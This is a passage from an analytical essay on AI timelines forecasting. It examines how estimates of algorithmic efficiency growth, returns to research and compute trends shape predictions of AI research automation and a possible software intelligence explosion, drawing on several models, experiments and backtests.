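Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date "independently". The measures are fairly independent, so their agreement is some evidence for the date. But all three dates come from the same projection of effective compute, and an error in it would shift them all. He also chose the parameters himself, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

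The revision also corrects a mistake in how the model linked time horizon to effective compute. The forecasters had treated today's progress as if people alone produced it, although AI already helped a little. For example, suppose that effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, 0.1 of them thanks to AI, and that the time horizon doubles every 4 months. Each doubling then takes 0.5 orders of magnitude, but the old calibration would have counted only the 1.4 from people and arrived at 0.47. With effective compute growing by 1.5 a year, the model would then have the time horizon double every 3.7 months and predict the Automated Coder too early.

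### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's answer to his own question was METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Time horizon is gone, and Kwa enters the growth of A directly, at 5× a year in January 2026. The first of his two equations gives f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

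f = σ(v × [ln(A × C) − ln E_half]).

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and v determines how quickly capability turns into automation. The second equation gives the growth of A:

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^p × C^q × A^(1−φ).

L is the number of human researchers, and p and q set the returns to labour and compute. Kwa assumes that people work only on tasks AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention, and when it does 99%, a hundred times as much. Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious, since in the model AI never automates everything and research taste plays no separate role.

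Kwa drew the uncertain parameters at random many times, and the median date for 99% automation was in 2032. In most runs A rose 1,000- to 10-million-fold by 2035, and research output rose 300- to 3,000-fold. Only v and the difficulty exponent φ changed the date much. Both would have to be at the slow end of their ranges to delay 99% automation beyond 2036.

Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model is "extremely sensitive to time horizon", with its forecast swinging from 2028 to 2049 in a way he would not endorse. His own results are steady partly because of the ranges he chose, which he calls educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. His range for v implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, which at his starting growth rates would take from 7 months to over a year and a half.

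The parameter v serves as a capability map, and one of Kwa's suggested ways to estimate it uses time horizon again. The figure of 5× a year is neither a residual from the series he forecasts nor a measurement. He also can't test the model on the past, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

Some of the caution comes from the parameter values rather than the model's structure. The first equation implies that 1/(1 − f) equals 1 + (A × C/E_half)^v, so once AI does nearly everything, the labour term grows as A^(pv). The exponent of A in the second equation then rises from 1 − φ to 1 − φ + pv. If pv were greater than φ, the growth rate of A would keep rising even with compute and staff held constant. In Kwa's ranges, pv is at most 0.23 and φ is at least 0.3, so this never happens.

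### Why the past growth of A matters even on trend

The past growth rate of A cancels out of an on-trend forecast if algorithms keep improving at their old rate, but it affects the forecast if AI labour speeds up research. For example, suppose that compute keeps growing 5× a year and that AI makes the logarithm of A grow 50% faster. If A had been growing 3× a year, algorithms accounted for 41% of the growth in effective compute, and capability grows 20% faster. If A had been growing 10× a year, their share was 59%, and capability grows 29% faster.

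The past also determines how hard research is. Economists summarise this in the returns to research effort, r. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho defines it through cumulative effort: if doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r, the returns are r. For steadily growing inputs this is

r = (growth of log A) / (growth of log research inputs).

Raising the estimate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 10× a year, with the same record of inputs, therefore multiplies r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. (Ho says "several-fold", which is a little high.)

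Suppose that AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The doublings speed up if r is above 1, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, and slow down if r is below 1. If research inputs have grown 4× a year and A has grown 3× a year, r is 0.79 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If A has instead grown 10× a year, r is 1.66 and each doubling takes 24% less time.

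Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Ho says, crediting Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, that estimates of r in the literature rely on his 2024 figure for algorithmic progress of about 3× a year. His current guess of 10× a year would make an explosion look much more likely.

Ho then gives a reason to lower r again. Existing models count gains in A from scaling up training compute as gains from research. In the earlier comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, those gains came to about 1.87× a year, and the last column below shows r calculated after removing that amount.

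| Measured growth of A | Returns (r) | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Returns without the gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 0.79 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| 6× a year | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10× a year | 1.66 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 20× a year | 2.16 | 0.69 | 1.71 |

At 6× a year, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on the correction. Its size is very uncertain, and improvements in data might need less extra compute, in which case AI researchers could make them quickly. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

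Kwa draws φ and the 5× annual growth in A independently, although the two are linked historically. In his model, A's growth rate settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by φ. If inputs grew in the past about as fast as he expects them to grow until 2029, the midpoints of his ranges for p and q imply a φ of about 0.73 when A grows 3× a year, 0.50 at 5× and 0.35 at 10×. All three values lie within his range for φ, which is one of the two parameters that most affect the date he forecasts.

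In the AI Futures Model, the equivalent test compares φ with the number of doublings in research taste per doubling of effective compute. A footnote to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives December medians of 0.315 for φ and 0.248 for taste, so each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead. The median for taste would have to be only 27% higher to reach the threshold, and Lifland has since raised his estimates of AI research taste, which brings it closer.

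A higher estimate of A's past growth would lower φ, but it would also spread the same historical improvement in skill over more doublings of effective compute, so taste would appear to improve less with each doubling. If compute grows 5× a year, raising the estimate of A's growth from 3× to 10× a year would multiply the ratio of taste gains to φ by about 1.45, rather than the 2.1 that the change in φ alone would give. That is still more than the gap in the median case.

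## Measuring efficiency with data other than the forecast's target

Forecasts that model AI research still need a figure for the past growth of A, and it should not come from the scores they are predicting. Using a different benchmark only partly solves this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, so an estimate of A from that scale contains much of the same information as the time horizons. Training models specifically to measure A gives evidence that is much more independent, but this has been done only at small scale so far.

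### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separates better training methods from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they picked one open model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers then trained recipes from one year on data from another:

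1. They used training budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, calculated as 6ND, and gave every model the same tokenizer and context length.
2. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection.
3. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would not have worked as a common measure, because the models had learned from different texts.
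4. They found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or data matched the older one's score, and divided the older one's budget by it.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year, and better recipes gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year, with a one-standard-deviation interval of 1.49× to 1.65×.

The joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years, well below the 44× from multiplying the separate gains, so a new recipe seems to add little once the data are new. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. But if data cause most of that variation, this sum can fit well even when the gains overlap. The grid also has only one training run per combination,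 so it can't measure the overlap precisely.

The Pile scored well below the older OpenWebText, which shows how much the choice of test matters. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including computer code, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, and little of that helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The researchers expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it has much more text. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens and one of 10^20 needs 18 billion, twice what OpenWebText contains. Their order could therefore change just above the largest compute budget tested.

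The experiment is close to one that Beren had proposed to test the claim that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Beren's evidence was that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. Beren proposed fixing the compute, training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year, and seeing where the gains came from. Beren was confident that most would come from the data, and at this scale they did. Beren suggested using the Pile as the 2022 data, which would have made the gain from newer data look even larger on OLMES because the Pile gives such a low baseline on that test.

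Beren's argument also covers synthetic text, questions written by paid experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning. The experiment tested none of these, and most of its collections were selected from the same archive of web pages. Progress from filtering that archive is finite, because developers can only filter a fixed stock of text so many times.

The experiment's largest budget was also about 50 million times smaller than the training run for Grok 4, and the researchers give several reasons why frontier gains may differ:

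- **Recipes may matter more at scale.** Many changes were made to keep large runs stable or to handle long texts, and a small run doesn't need them.
- **Filtering may matter less at scale.** A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb it. Mohri and colleagues' results on data filtering point the same way.
- **Some improvements don't count.** The experiment leaves out better tokenizers, cheaper running costs and reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains of the past two years.
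- **The settings were only partly tuned.** The researchers concentrated on the learning rate and think the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their error bars.

The 1.57× is therefore a good measurement of a narrow quantity. It falls just inside the 1.5× to 64× interval around Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3× a year. It also resembles Steven Byrnes's guess about nanochat in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which attributed 8× to data and 5× to learning algorithms. But a forecaster who used it for frontier models would be assuming that the errors at small scale happen to cancel.

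### Other experiments, done and proposed

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested individual changes to nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2. They divided the number of training steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. (If the modified model never got there, they used its own best loss as the target.)

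| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale, and the last two "compute-dependent". The second label fits the direction of the results, but the first is doubtful because the combined gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps in full training.

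The figures for the last two changes in the larger model are also suspect. Both modified models reached a lower loss than the unmodified one, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

FlashAttention, which rearranges calculations to suit the chip's memory, cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 but barely changed the number of steps. The benefit is higher utilisation, so it should be counted in C rather than A.

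Comparing existing model families is cheaper but less controlled. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families, including Gopher (2021) and Cerebras-GPT (2023), each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it finds an efficiency gain of more than 10× without distillation or synthetic data. Both the recipe and the data changed between families, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

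Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from historical statistics and should run experiments. They were asking whether AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, but each of their proposals would also settle a question about the multiplier.

| Experiment | What it would identify | Why a forecaster needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Train models with controlled combinations of algorithms and data | How much of A comes from data | Progress may slow if good data run short |
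| Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover | How far algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments | A slowdown in compute may also slow A |
| Take algorithms that work in small runs and train them at larger budgets | How each gain changes with scale | A value from small runs may be wrong at the frontier |

The September 2026 experiment is a small version of the first. The second would be the most useful for forecasts of a compute slowdown, but it would be hard to run cleanly because researchers with small budgets can read the papers of those with large ones. The third needs frontier-scale training runs, which few organisations can afford, to give a full answer.

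Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the returns to research depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Combining their estimates of the growth in OpenAI's compute and staff with algorithmic progress of 3× a year gives returns of about 0.96, just under the threshold for an explosion. With 1.57× a year, the same formula gives 0.39. That lower figure leaves out post-training and anything that works only at scale, so it illustrates the sensitivity of the calculation but is no reason to dismiss an explosion.

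### When a developer leaves the compute trend

If a new model beats an older one despite using less training compute, the efficiency multiplier must have risen, whatever the elasticity of capability to compute. The best-known case is GPT-5, released in August 2025, which Epoch AI thinks very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February.

The size of the rise still depends on the elasticity. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Taking the paper's k of 0.168, the capability gained per unit of log compute, equal compute would imply an efficiency gain of

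e^(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28×.

Since GPT-5 used less compute, the true gain would be larger. But k comes from Meta's models. The gain is about 110× using the lowest k among Meta's three model families (0.12) and about 16× using the highest (0.20).

The same calculation gives very different results for other pairs of OpenAI models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, and Epoch AI puts o3's training compute at less than three times GPT-4's.

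| Comparison | Change in training compute | Gain in capability | Implied growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10× | 0.49 | 1.8× in about two years |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Less than 1× | 0.56 | Over 28× in about five months |
| GPT-4 to o3 | Less than 3× | 0.91 | Over 75× in about two years |

Algorithmic progress was steadier than the first two rows suggest, with almost none for two years and then a leap in five months. OpenAI already had a reasoning model in September 2024, but GPT-4.5 was not one. The first row therefore omits an improvement that existed when GPT-4.5 came out, and the second row counts all of it in the following five months. The third row avoids this problem and implies at least 8× a year, or between 5× and 22× with the other values of k. That agrees fairly well with the paper's main estimate of 6×, but it is not independent confirmation, because it uses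 the same scores and the same k.

The first row is a small success for compute-based forecasting. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how scores rise with compute. It then predicted how far GPT-4.5 should be ahead of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted or better, which suggests that an elasticity measured on one company's models can carry over to another's. The test is valid only if the figure for GPT-4.5's compute was estimated without using benchmark scores. The figure in Epoch AI's list of large models was derived from them.

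Post-training explains much of the jump to GPT-5. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods with a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, a developer could match that model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. A tenfold gain would leave a factor of about three out of the 28 for better data, other improvements and errors in k.

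According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 had a smaller compute budget because OpenAI had found a better method but lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5. If so, better algorithms were part of the reason compute fell, which makes this an example of selection bias rather than a random change in compute.

Distillation could invalidate the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, including that model's compute might raise GPT-5's total above GPT-4.5's.

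Whether compute fell depends on how it is defined. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses R&D compute as its input, so in that model GPT-5 isn't evidence of a departure from the trend. A forecaster who wants to learn from such departures has to define compute before looking at the scores.

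### Testing forecasts against later scores

A better multiplier should lead to better forecasts, and researchers can test this on past data:

1. Choose a cut-off date and use only the scores, compute estimates and benchmarks available by then.
2. Estimate the past growth of capability (y) and compute (c) from the trend, and the compute elasticity (γ) from models that share a recipe.
3. Forecast later scores by direct extrapolation, by a chain with a residual multiplier, and by a chain with an independently measured one.
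4. Give both chains the compute that developers actually went on to use, which tests the step from compute to capability. Then repeat with compute as forecast at the cut-off, which tests the whole chain.
5. Compare the errors, separating periods when compute kept to its trend from periods when it didn't. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

Let c′ be the growth of compute after the cut-off and g* the independent estimate of the multiplier's growth. The three forecasts of capability growth are then

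direct extrapolation: y

residual chain: y + γ(c′ − c)

independent chain: γ(c′ + g*).

The table applies them to the time horizon, using the earlier worked example, in which the horizon grew 3.3× a year, compute grew 3.9× a year, and γ was 0.454.

| Forecast | Yearly growth if compute stays on trend | Yearly growth if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extrapolation | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| Chain with residual multiplier | 3.3× | 2.4× |
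| Chain with A growing 3× a year (Ho and colleagues) | 3.0× | 2.2× |
| Chain with A growing 1.57× a year (crossed experiment) | 2.3× | 1.7× |

Even after compute growth halves, the first two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.4 after one year and 2.5 after three. Both differences are much smaller than the width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, so a useful test would need many models and several years of slower compute growth, or a benchmark with less measurement error.

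Nobody appears to have published this three-way comparison. The closest is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which compares training compute with release date as a predictor. It divides 38 models into four groups by date and predicts each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups. Some methods predict benchmark scores directly. Others first predict a general measure of capability, either Elo (a rating based on which answers users prefer) or PC-1 (a single number that summarises scores on many benchmarks). The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

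| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date did better than compute in the two-step methods and gave the best result overall. This is mild evidence for direct extrapolation, but the compute-based methods had no efficiency multiplier, so they counted a FLOP in 2024 the same as one in 2022, which no compute-chain model does. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models instead of only the best, compute beat the date, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. That makes sense, since compute differs between a large model and a small one released in the same month. The frontier test had very few models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months.

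Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how well compute predicts scores without any allowance for better algorithms. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they used thousands of open models, including versions that other people had post-trained. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, then checked whether this limit still held for models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In the earliest comparison, too many new models exceeded it on hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions.

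This is weaker support for a fixed relation between compute and capability than it sounds. If 96% of new models fall below a limit that should hold for 98%, the error is only two percentage points, but twice as many models as expected exceed the limit. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year amounts to only 1.3× in three months, which such a test could easily miss. Zhang and colleagues compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test predictions for larger training runs.

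Their longer comparison, which added about 2,400 open models released up to March 2026, is more informative. The old limits mostly held except in mathematics, where the limit rose mainly for models with the most compute. Over that period, the best open models gained much less from better algorithms on tests of knowledge than in mathematics, so a single multiplier would have been wrong for one or the other.

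One frozen forecast also covered a period when compute growth changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended the frontier trend from September 2024 and found that this slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. During that year, according to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models grew more slowly than people had expected. If its growth had fallen below the earlier trend, a residual chain given the true compute figures would have predicted less progress than the straight line and made a larger error. A chain with an independent multiplier could have done better, but only if the forecaster had chosen a high enough multiplier in advance.

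### What to report with a multiplier

Others can check a multiplier only if they know what it measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, which is reasonable for a summary, but a forecast needs more detail. The table compares this range with the September 2026 experiment.

| Item | Crossed experiment | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
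| Reference algorithm | GPT-2 recipe trained on OpenWebText | Not given |
| Scale | 10^19 FLOP | Not given |
| Benchmark | OLMES | "Equivalent performance" |
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | "In recent years" |
| Data source | New training runs, with compute calculated as 6ND | A 2024 study |

Someone who knows the reference algorithm and the scale can repeat the comparison or test whether the gain holds in a larger run. The benchmark entry should include the score at which the forecaster measured the gain. A reader can tell from the period whether the rate includes one-off changes such as the arrival of reasoning models.

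The forecaster should take the most care in describing the data source. The description should cover which compute was counted, including post-training, teacher models and synthetic data, and how much of it is estimated. The forecaster should also state whether the multiplier was calculated using the scores being forecast, or others closely correlated with them. If it was, the forecaster should publish the direct extrapolation as well.
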